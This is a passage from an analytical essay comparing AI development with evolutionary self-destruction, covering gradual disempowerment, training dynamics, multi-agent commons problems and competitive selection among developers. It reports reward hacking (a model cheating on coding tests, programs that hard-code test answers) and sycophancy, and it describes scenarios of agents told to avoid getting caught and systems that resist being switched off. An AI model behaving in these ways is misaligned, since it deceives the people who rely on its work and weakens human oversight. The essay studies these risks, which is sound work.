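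A failure in a model's parameters or in a lineage of models harms people only if someone deploys the model, and those people are bystanders. It is also unclear how much natural selection acts on lineages. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) lists several things natural selection normally works with that AI seems to lack or barely have, including large populations of variants, reproduction, and generations that die.

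Developers could ruin their own industry if each cut safety testing to keep up with the others and a serious accident then turned the public against all of them. This would resemble evolutionary suicide, except that most of the people killed would be outside the industry.

The last row is the only one in which the competing parties are made up of the people at risk, so it is the closest match to a population that destroys itself.

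### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It first explains why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but the paper puts at least as much weight on the systems' dependence on people to run. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes can ignore its citizens more easily.

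AI that does people's work would remove this dependence. A company that replaces staff with AI gets workers that can be copied cheaply and run without rest, and it avoids minimum wages and social security contributions. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the next replacement easier. States automate their armies and administrations to keep up with other states. All of this can happen without any adopter intending harm or any AI system seeking power.

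Suppose that 1,000 business owners can each save $1 million by automating a department. Each decision also destroys $2 million worth of human influence over institutions, and all 1,000 owners share that loss equally. An owner who automates gains $1 million and bears $2,000 of the resulting damage. If all of them automate, each gains $1 million and loses $2 million. Nobody can really put a price on influence, but the incentives are those of a commons problem.

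Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. A government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but its citizens would then rely on the state for that income, and the state would no longer depend on them.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are well off but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what governments do. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, but their central claim is about a permanent loss of influence, which people could survive.

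Estep describes a similar transfer of control within AI companies. Estep argues that today's leading models have no final goal that would lead them to protect themselves or gather resources, but the people who run them defend them against attack, upgrade them and buy them chips and energy. This partially answers Zador and LeCun, since the owners of an AI without a survival instinct may still have reasons to preserve it. Unlike an AI with a survival instinct, though, the owners can change their minds about preserving it.

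### Does the scenario meet the four conditions?

In gradual disempowerment, the competing variants are organizations and states, which differ in how much they hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect those that resist to lose out eventually to those that do not. Organizations copy one another, which is looser than biological inheritance but can still spread a practice. Handing over work also brings a private gain while damaging a shared base, provided that it really does reduce people's influence.

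The evidence for a collapse threshold is much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues assume that one may exist and list the search for tipping points as a research priority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do find a threshold in a model, but it concerns human skill, which is not the same as influence. In their model, skill $H$ and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, $D$, both run from 0 to 1, and skill changes at the rate

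$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning, which requires practice on tasks that people still do themselves and is faster for those who already have some skill. The small number $\varepsilon$ allows slow relearning from nothing. The second term is forgetting, which increases with delegation. People delegate more when the AI's capability, $K$, exceeds their own skill, so a loss of skill leads to more delegation and a further loss. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, but was 0.59 when $K$ was 0.85 and 0.16 when $K$ was 0.90.

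Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting from real cases. For example, after 19 experienced doctors had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks, their rate of finding precancerous growths without it had fallen by 21%. Such cases show that skills fade, but not that they collapse at a threshold, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They also use test scores to estimate $K$ for real systems, and treat the results as upper bounds. The estimates are 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. If these estimates are right, AI passed the threshold years ago, so either the collapse is slow or test scores are a poor measure of $K$.

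*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives another collapse point, this time in people's capacity to adapt. This collapse point also follows from the model's assumptions about how people learn, so the two results are not independent observations of a threshold.

But people could be harmed without a sudden collapse. In many models of evolutionary suicide, a gradual decline stops short of extinction because exploiters do badly when almost no one is left to exploit. A company that automates does not depend on other people's influence in this way, so automation could remain profitable as that influence fell to zero. For now, automation is limited because companies need customers with money, and most customers live on wages. That limit would disappear if AI-run businesses could prosper by trading mainly with one another.

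Without a threshold, the question is whether people could regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment would be irreversible in this sense. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it would be, arguing that votes, strikes and protests work only while institutions need people's cooperation. Their argument is also relevant to the fourth condition.

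### Would people let it happen, and would everyone lose?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that speeds up the decline and treats people as onlookers. He points to the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. He is probably right that people will resist, but his examples are less encouraging about whether they will succeed, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance and policing to make revolt harder.

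Another objection is that some people would keep their power. The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the Alignment Forum, accept that wages may vanish but point out that people would still own the companies and the machines. All income would go to these human owners unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. Power would then be concentrated in a small group, and the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have good reason to avoid losing it. They could also ask truthful AI advisers for warnings, if developers had learned to make AI reliably do what people intend. The notes' guess is that all humans could still lose power, but that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

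However, owners need courts and police to enforce their claims. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, also on the Alignment Forum, criticizes the habit of relying on the state to correct the economy, or on culture to correct the state, when all three are coming to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting from a strong position. But they lost it to other people, so their decline is not evidence that everyone could lose power at once.

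The objection therefore weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it gives people who own little capital no reason to worry less. They are the most likely victims in this scenario, and a small elite might survive with its power intact.

### Cyanobacteria and oxygen

In one biological case, the victims were bystanders. Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water, releasing oxygen as waste. When they first appeared, most other life did not need oxygen and had little defence against the damage it does to cells. For a long time, dissolved iron and volcanic gases absorbed most of the oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air, and much of the planet became hostile to earlier forms of life.

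Cyanobacteria spread because water and sunlight were plentiful. The oxygen that poisoned their neighbours was a by-product, not the reason they spread. They could tolerate it themselves, so the damage to others did not stop them, and they are still common today. Although this was not suicide, it is a better model of harm to humans than the driving Y or the cheating bacteria, because the cyanobacteria did not need the organisms they harmed.

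The extent of the die-off is uncertain because microbes leave few fossils. Many species that cannot tolerate oxygen survived in mud and deep water, and their descendants also live in animals' guts. AI also differs from cyanobacteria in that it still needs people to make its chips, run its power stations and pay for its services, so a disaster that killed most people now would stop the AI systems too. The comparison becomes closer only as this dependence weakens, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

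### No replacement population

Life has long consisted of many partly separate populations, which kept local failures from ending life as a whole. When Ratzke and colleagues' *Paenibacillus* poisoned a flask, the same species lived on elsewhere, and when one line failed, survivors from another could take its place. A civilization that shares its markets, computer networks and AI models is more like just one of the sealed rooms in Rönn's thought experiment, which makes the worry about AI stronger.

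Human societies used to have similar protection. Kulveit and colleagues note that cultural practices that severely harmed a community typically disappeared when rivals outcompeted that community. If all communities adopt the same harmful practice at about the same time, there may be no healthier rival to replace them.

Jedlička expects AI to spread through the United States, the European Union and China at different speeds and with different results, because their laws and institutions differ. He therefore rejects Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". If he is right, some countries could learn from the failures of others, and people there might keep their influence.

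But being split into groups protects a species only if the groups that damage themselves also shrink, as the group full of cheaters did in the earlier example. Countries that hand more decisions to AI might instead become richer and stronger while their people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries with the most disempowered populations could end up with the most powerful economies. Competition between countries would then favour handing decisions to AI over keeping people in charge, despite the damage.

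## Does gradient descent share the flaw that lets selection destroy a population?

Natural selection can ruin a population because a trait spreads according to what it does for its carriers, even if it harms everyone else. Gradient descent also takes small steps without foresight. Whether it has the same flaw depends on which effects determine the direction of each step.

### The two update rules

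A modern AI model can have billions of parameters, and gradient descent adjusts all of them at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

This is the rule from the taxi-fare example, with the same loss $L$ and step size $\eta$, but $\theta$ is now a list of parameters. The gradient, $\nabla L$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The arrow means the new list of parameters replaces the old one.

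Biologists have a similar rule for selection, the Lande equation. For a single trait, when offspring copy their parents exactly, it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = V s$$

The left side is the change in the population's average trait over one generation. The variance of the trait, $V$, measures how much individuals differ. The slope of fitness, $s$, is how much more an individual reproduces, relative to the average, for each extra unit of the trait. With several traits, $V$ becomes a table of variances and covariances, and $s$ becomes a list of slopes.

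The equation follows from the Price equation, because a covariance is a slope multiplied by a variance. In the earlier example, types A and B had fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8 relative to the average, so $s$ is 0.4. The trait is 1 in half the population and 0 in the other half, so its variance is 0.25. Multiplying $s$ by the variance gives 0.1, the same change as before.

Both rules multiply a slope by a factor that sets the step size. An engineer chooses $\eta$, while $V$ depends on how varied the population is, so a population of identical individuals cannot move, however steep the slope.

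The likeness extends to most learning methods, according to Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, writes every update in the form

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

The force $f$ is usually the slope of performance, and the metric $M$ rescales it. The bias $b$ includes momentum carried over from earlier steps, and $\xi$ is random noise. The Lande equation is the term $Mf$, and plain gradient descent is the same term with a fixed step size as the metric. Frank also shows that the slopes measured across a population become ordinary gradients as its members grow nearly identical, so the formula can describe either a varied population or a single model.

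However, Frank presents this law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It divides a change into parts equally accurately whether the change is ruinous or beneficial, so we cannot use it to determine whether training and selection lead to similar outcomes.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a more specific result. Neuroevolution trains a neural network by random mutation, without calculating any slopes. They studied a very simple version:

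1. Add a small random number, of typical size $\sigma$, to every parameter.
2. Calculate the change in the loss, $\Delta L$.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen, keep the mutation with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$, and otherwise return to the previous network. A larger $\beta$ makes the procedure stricter.
4. Repeat.

The procedure rejects harmful mutations more often than helpful ones, so the network's loss tends to fall. When the mutations are very small, the average over many runs matches gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. In the taxi-fare example, one step of gradient descent moved $\theta$ from 5 to 4.6. With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, neuroevolution would need more than 2,000 mutations to move that far on average. Whitelam and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the match holds approximately for mutations of ordinary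 size, in both shallow and deep networks.

The procedure involves only one network at a time, which a mutated copy either replaces or doesn't, and Whitelam and colleagues point out that it needs no population. The result therefore doesn't prove that evolution and training are the same thing. Whitelam and colleagues add that more complicated kinds of neuroevolution, such as those that also mutate a network's layout, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

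### When selection climbs a fixed hill

The match also depends on the loss being a fixed function, so that the same parameters always receive the same loss. Natural selection is like this when an individual's fitness depends only on its own trait and a steady environment. Thick fur in a cold climate comes close, since it keeps an animal warm however thick its neighbours' fur is. Selection then moves the population up a fixed fitness function, much as gradient descent moves parameters down a fixed loss function.

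Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, recount that the geneticist Sewall Wright popularized this picture of hill-climbing but recognized that it fails when selection is frequency-dependent. They argue that such selection is the rule in nature and that evolution rarely maximizes any fixed quantity. In one of their examples, male side-blotched lizards have three mating strategies. Territorial males do well where most males guard their mates, mate-guarders do well among sneakers, and sneakers do well among territorial males. The strategies can displace one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, so no quantity steadily increases.

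Gradient descent on a fixed loss cannot cycle if its steps are small enough, because every step lowers the loss and a cycle would have to return to the loss where it began.

### Two slopes that point in opposite directions

The model of bacteria that share an enzyme shows where selection and optimization part. An individual that contributes $x$, in a population with average contribution $X$ and density $N$, grows at the rate

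$$g = 2XN - N^2 - 0.5 - 0.5x$$

Suppose everyone contributes 1.5, so the stable density is 2.5 and $g$ is zero. An individual's own contribution affects its growth rate only through the cost, so the slope of its growth rate with respect to that contribution is $-0.5$. Selection follows this slope. The benefit, $2XN$, is the same for every individual, so its covariance with contribution in the Price equation is zero.

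Now suppose that an optimizer adjusts the contribution of the whole population to increase its growth rate. $X$ rises together with $x$, and the slope is

$$-0.5 + 2N = -0.5 + 5 = +4.5$$

The optimizer therefore moves in the opposite direction from selection, along a slope nine times as steep. The stable density falls from 2.5 to 2.27 if selection lowers everyone's contribution to 1.4, and rises to 2.72 if the optimizer raises the contribution to 1.6. The two slopes have opposite signs whenever the density $N$ is above 0.25. Stable densities in this model are never below 1, so selection moves contributions in the wrong direction at every stable density.

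Dieckmann and Ferrière give a general equation for evolution by small, rare mutations that makes the omission visible:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu\,\sigma^2 N^*(x)\,\left.\frac{\partial f(x', x)}{\partial x'}\right|_{x'=x}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that an offspring is a mutant, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of mutation sizes, and $N^*(x)$ is the stable size of a population with trait $x$. The function $f(x', x)$ is the invasion fitness of a mutant with trait $x'$ among residents with trait $x$. The last factor is the slope of that fitness when only the mutant's trait changes. For the bacteria, $f$ is $-0.5(x' - x)$, so the slope is again $-0.5$. The equation has no term for how fitness would change if the whole population changed together.

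The ranking of variants never changes in this example, so selection steadily improves one quantity, the private cost $0.5x$, by reducing it. The population dies because this quantity leaves out everything that keeps the population alive. Whether hill-climbing is harmful depends on what the optimized quantity includes.

### One model has no rivals inside it

In ordinary training, gradient descent behaves like the optimizer of the whole population, because all of a model's parameters share a single loss. Suppose that raising one parameter slightly would reduce the error on some outputs by 1 and increase the error on others by 3. The loss would rise by 2, so gradient descent lowers the parameter. The parameter has no separate score that could improve at the expense of the rest of the network, and no offspring that could spread.

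Gradient descent therefore lacks competing variants, the first of the four conditions for self-destruction. Developers sometimes create competing variants by training several copies of a model and keeping the best. But if each copy is scored separately on the same loss, no copy gains by damaging something the others need.

This difference is more basic than the one Barnett and colleagues stress, which is that gradient descent controls a model much more finely than selection controls an animal. Fine control would not help if each parameter had its own reward. The claim that AI development works by the same mechanism as evolutionary suicide is false when one model is trained on fixed data, but it is more plausible when a model influences its own data or when several models learn together.

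### Models that change their own data

Predictions can alter what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and use the bank as an example. They measure a model by its performative risk, which is its average loss on the data that appear once people are using it:

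$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z; \theta)]$$

Here $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, $Z$ is an item drawn from that distribution, $\ell$ is the loss on that item, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means finding the best model for the data collected under the previous model. Retraining accounts for how $\theta$ affects the predictions but ignores how it affects the data.

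The procedure can converge to a stable point, a model that is the best available for the data it produces. A stable point generally differs from an optimal point, which is a model with the lowest performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formula can also describe a simplified bank. Half the loan applicants belong to a risky group and half to a safe group. If the model predicts a default chance of $0.5 + \theta$ for the risky group, the true chance becomes $0.7 + 0.2\theta$, because pessimistic predictions lead to expensive loans. For the safe group, the prediction is $0.5 - \theta$ and the true chance is $0.3 - 0.2\theta$.

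The bank first predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, and 70% of the risky group default. After retraining, the model predicts 70% for that group, their loans become more expensive, and 74% default. The next model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The figures approach 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. At this stable point, the bank's data seem to confirm that its model was right all along.

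The optimal point is a prediction of about 83% for the risky group, of whom about 77% then default. These predictions are less accurate as probabilities than those at the stable point, but their average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because a larger share of the group defaults, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. If the bank retrained from there, its prediction would drift back to 75%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that an optimal point need not be stable.

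The bank's optimal point does not benefit anyone in the risky group. An optimizer that accounts for its effect on the world will use that effect to lower its loss, which is good for people only if the loss measures something they care about.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that for well-behaved losses, stable and optimal points lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. They also show that retraining may never settle when the response is strong or abrupt. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

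Retraining can also settle on the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with a simple loss. With numbers chosen for convenience, the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and deploying the model sets the data value $z$ to $0.75\theta$. Lower losses are better, and here they can be negative.

| Deployed model ($\theta$) | Loss once deployed | Best model for the resulting data | Loss of that model on the same data |
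|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.42 | −0.09 |

The model with $\theta = 1$ is one of the two best possible, with a loss of $-0.25$. Retraining seems to lower the loss to $-0.28$, but deploying the new model shifts the data and raises its loss to $-0.14$. Each later round also seems to lower the loss but raises it after deployment, until the process settles at $\theta = 0$, where the loss is zero and no permitted model is worse.

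Among the cases that involve a single model, this example comes closest to evolutionary suicide. Each new model beats the last one under the conditions the last one created, just as each mutant beats the residents, and the overall result keeps getting worse. But the decline ends with a model that keeps working badly, without reaching a threshold beyond which nothing can survive. Miller and colleagues built their example to show what is possible, so it provides little evidence about how often retraining goes wrong in practice.

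Miller and colleagues propose a remedy that has no counterpart in natural selection. The developer estimates how deployment shifts the data and then includes that shift in the optimization. In their example, this would restore the missing part of the slope. But the developer has to know that the shift is happening, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that such feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

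The same paper describes a loop in which a group gradually disappears from the training data. Suppose a speech-recognition system works slightly worse for people with a rare accent. Some of them stop using it, so the next version is trained on fewer recordings of that accent and works even worse for the remaining speakers. The average error among current users could keep falling throughout, because the people the system served badly have left.

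Language models can produce this kind of feedback too. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes it in self-evolving systems, where an update can change the data the model later trains on. As more of a model's training data come from its own activity, it becomes less safe to assume that the data are fixed.

### Several learners and one resource

Gradient descent shares the flaw more fully when several models learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each model has its own reward, a score that training tries to raise. In the simplest method, each model treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings and improves its own behaviour by following the slope of its own reward with respect to its own parameters. This is the same kind of slope that selection follows.

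How much this matters depends on the number of learners. Suppose $n$ learning programs replace the bacteria, each choosing its own contribution $x$ and receiving its own growth rate $g$ as its reward. Each learner's contribution has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so the slope of its reward is $2N/n - 0.5$. At a density of $N = 2.5$, this gives the following slopes.

| Number of learners | Slope of one learner's reward | What the learner does |
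|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.5 | contributes more |
| 2 | +2 | contributes more |
| 10 | 0 | stays where it is |
| 100 | −0.45 | contributes less |
| 1,000 | −0.495 | contributes less |

The training method is the same in every row. A single learner bears all the consequences of its actions, so it behaves like the optimizer of the whole population. With a hundred learners, each receives only a hundredth of the benefit it creates, and all of them cut their contributions.

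Researchers have studied this problem with simulated resources for about a decade. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) is an early example. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward, and a common-pool resource is one that many users share and can use up, such as a fishery. According to *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), work in this area has confirmed that groups of reinforcement learners cannot avoid a tragedy of the commons without some added mechanism, such as learning to punish those who take too much or keeping track of reputations.

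*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) suggests a milder mechanism. It starts from the observation that people often manage shared resources successfully even when no outside authority changes their incentives. It then lets the learners observe an arbitrary signal, which need not tell them anything about the resource. If a light alternated between red and blue, for example, half of a fishing fleet could learn to fish on red and the other half on blue. The boats would then take turns, with each still pursuing its own reward.

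These simulations have competing learners, private gains that damage a shared base, and a threshold if the resource cannot regrow once it is gone. The learners do not reproduce, so the process is not natural selection, but it can exhaust a resource for the same reason. The consequences are much milder because a researcher can restart the simulation, which would not be possible if a learner were deployed in a real market or power grid.

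For now, developers do not usually produce advanced AI this way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although these will soon interact. That weakens the comparison between training and evolutionary suicide. It also means the usual tests would miss the problem, since a model that behaves well alone may still help exhaust a resource when a thousand others do the same.

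The problem could return when separately trained models interact. Suppose several firms deploy trading systems in one market, and each retrains its system every month on recent prices, which partly reflect what the other systems did. Each firm treats its rivals' behaviour as part of the data and ignores how its own changes will affect those rivals, so separate retraining becomes a slow form of multi-agent learning.

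### A bad loss is a different failure

Gradient descent has its own characteristic failure, which is to minimize a badly chosen loss. Barnett and colleagues reject the forecast of catastrophe but count this failure among the most plausible future risks from AI, because it already happens. They mention reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In two cases they discuss from 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic.

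Suppose a model has to write a program and is scored by how many of ten automatic tests the program passes. A program that attempts the actual task passes nine. A program that recognizes the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers passes all ten, but is useless on any other input. Training that rewards only the number of tests passed will favour the second program. Breeders have the same problem when they select animals by a badly chosen criterion.

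This differs from evolutionary suicide because the quantity that training improves stays improved. The cheating program passes more tests and will go on passing them. The loss falls as intended, and the damage is to the program's usefulness, which the loss does not measure. In the bacterial model, every successful mutant grows faster than its neighbours, but the population as a whole stops growing.

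A bad loss can be dangerous without a population, competition or a mind. This supports, more directly than biology does, the claim that mindless optimization can do harm, because the evidence comes from AI itself. But cheating on a programming test is much less serious than a catastrophe, and developers could see and try to correct the examples that Barnett and colleagues accept.

The remedies differ as well. A developer can deal with the cheating program by adding tests that the model has not seen, or by checking how the program works. Improving how each learner is scored separately will not save a shared resource, because every learner may already be doing what its owner wants. Hammond and colleagues similarly point out that conflict can occur among AI agents that faithfully serve people with opposed interests.

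It helps to make each learner's reward include its effect on the others. Suppose each of the hundred learners in the earlier example is rewarded with the group's average growth rate instead of its own. The slope for each becomes $4.5/100$, or $+0.045$, so all of them start to contribute more. The slope is shallow because one learner has little influence on the average. A developer that trains all hundred learners can make this change by rewriting the reward, but if the learners belong to a hundred rival companies, no company can make it for the others.

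## Does competition between AI developers work like natural selection?

AI companies have no common owner who could change their incentives. They compete for customers, investors and staff, and armed forces compete for military advantage. According to one well-known argument, this competition is a form of natural selection that will shape AI whatever individual developers intend.

### Hendrycks's argument

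Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

- **Variation:** many different AI systems will exist, because an army and an advertising agency need different things from them.
- **Heredity:** new systems resemble old ones. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Nothing has to reproduce, because the Price equation requires only that successive versions be similar.
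- **Differential fitness:** people adopt and imitate some systems more than others.

Companies and armed forces do the selecting when they adopt whatever helps them beat their rivals. In Hendrycks's illustration, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first has and a few more, so it tends to do better and spread. A system that is hard to switch off also outlasts one that is easy to remove. People who check an AI's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking, because checking costs money. Hendrycks expects the most influential systems to end up selfish, by which he means that they spread their own information at people's expense.

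Hendrycks draws his evidence that this has begun from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, would easily beat Deep Blue and can learn other games, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Developers of large language models discovered some of their models' abilities only after releasing them. He concludes that competition has repeatedly led developers to give up safety for performance.

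The history fits his argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. A laboratory with no rivals would also have preferred AlphaZero, because it plays better. And a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing natural selection from deliberate selection by people, because competition limits people's choices. Boudry and Friederich think the distinction is crucial, because people still control which AI systems get copied, just as breeders control which dogs reproduce.

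### What would a formal model need?

The economist Tyler Cowen complains that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80% without a formal model to support it. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he notes that biology and economics have many such models. He asks for one in which people keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and can use principal–agent contracts, which reward an agent for serving someone who cannot watch everything it does. If AI systems did no useful work under such contracts, people might stop investing in them, and idleness would not spread.

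Lewontin's conditions imply that traits which help a system get copied will spread, but they do not identify those traits. In a market, which traits help depends on what buyers want and what they can detect. Svarc makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment*, replying to philosophers who expect strong pressure against building AI systems that are indifferent to humanity. He argues that if such pressure exists, the incentives to build systems with no desire to destroy humanity should be much stronger.

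But buyers can reject only the faults they notice. Hendrycks lists *appearing* useful, as well as being useful, among the traits that help a system spread. A model that included Cowen's first feature would therefore have to specify how often an AI can please people without serving them well.

### Do companies copy themselves well enough to evolve?

Yudkowsky, whose example of the male mice began the case for evolutionary self-destruction, doubts that companies evolve in any strong sense. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he responds to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and argues that the important question is how much pressure there is.

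One obstacle to natural selection among companies is that their traits are copied poorly. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a useful gene can last for millions of generations. A company's character depends largely on its senior people, who cannot be in two companies at once. Suppose a company spends $16 million more than average on safety, and each company that splits off keeps half its parent's extra spending. The extra spending falls to $8 million in the first generation of offshoots and $1 million by the fourth, which leaves little for selection to build on.

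Companies have also gone through too few generations for selection to shape them much. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and he puts companies at ten generations at most. Bankruptcy removes some incompetent companies, but it provides only a little information about what works. Most of the intricate design in a successful company comes from people thinking about it.

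The first obstacle does not apply to AI models, because a computer can copy a file of parameters exactly. But exact copies do not vary, so selection cannot favor one over another. Yudkowsky makes the same point about tiny self-copying machines whose instructions are encrypted so that any error makes them useless. The second obstacle remains for now, since a line of commercial models has had a handful of major versions, not hundreds.

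A reader commenting on the post points out an important gap in this argument. Evolution needs many generations to build something complex, but a single step can cause a disaster. The commenter imagines self-copying machines with a separate circuit that eventually stops them from copying. One mutation that disables the circuit would produce a line of machines that copies itself without limit.

Simple losses of this kind are common in evolutionary suicide, as when each bacterial mutant makes a little less enzyme than its neighbours. Cutting three weeks of safety tests from a release schedule is just as simple. Yudkowsky's objection therefore counts heavily against the idea that market competition will build elaborate survival instincts into AI, but much less against the idea that it will remove precautions.

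One of his own examples supports the second idea. A gene that saved a whole species from extinction would not become more common as a result, because carriers and non-carriers would benefit equally. Similarly, a company whose safety research prevents an industry-wide disaster gains no lead over rivals that did none.

### Imitation and foresight

AI development is an atypical case of Darwinian evolution because developers borrow ideas and use foresight. Boudry and Friederich point out that this happens in markets generally. Aircraft designers, for example, use trial and error, but they also understand aerodynamics and can predict what many changes will do.

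This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to acquire the drives of evolved animals. It is less reassuring about self-destruction, because a harmful practice can spread faster by imitation than by inheritance. In the bacterial model, a mutant could spread only by outgrowing its neighbours, whereas every company in an industry could copy a shortcut in safety testing within a single product cycle, without any of them going bankrupt. Companies can also copy good practices, so the effect of imitation depends on which practices are profitable.

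Foresight alone also has a limited effect. An executive may correctly predict that a shortcut will harm the whole industry and still take it, because rivals will take it anyway.

### Why flying and nuclear power became safer

Competition does not always erode safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer even as airlines and aircraft makers compete for business. Passengers care about safety, so companies publish their safety records and investigate every accident. A company that neglects safety can also fail. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious lapses in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Better engineering and regulation have also made flying safer.

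Nuclear power has a similar record. It now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Some analysts think the rules have become so strict that they hold back a technology that would reduce air pollution and climate change.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI catastrophe than aviation is. Airline passengers are both the customers and the main people at risk, so they can switch airlines. People who live near a reactor may have no say in who runs it, and most potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the same position. Both groups depend on regulators and courts to penalize carelessness.

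Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why regulating AI may be harder than regulating nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has anticipated. Engineers also understand a reactor far better than the inside of a large neural network. They argue that neither problem makes selection blind, since people bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But they add that some of those experiments went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, so a breeder's good intentions do not guarantee a safe result.

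Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people learned from accidents, and each accident left the rest of society able to respond. AI could become safer in the same way if its failures are small at first. But this process would not help after a first failure that killed most people or permanently removed their control.

### A race without reproduction

A market can ruin its participants without reproduction, inheritance, or careless companies replacing careful ones. If each company finds a harmful act profitable whatever the others do, incentives alone create a commons problem.

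*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of such a problem, in which several teams race to develop the first powerful AI. The model does not meet Cowen's request because it covers how developers behave but not how AI systems evolve. It has five assumptions.

1. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
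3. The team with the highest value of $c - s$ wins the race, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
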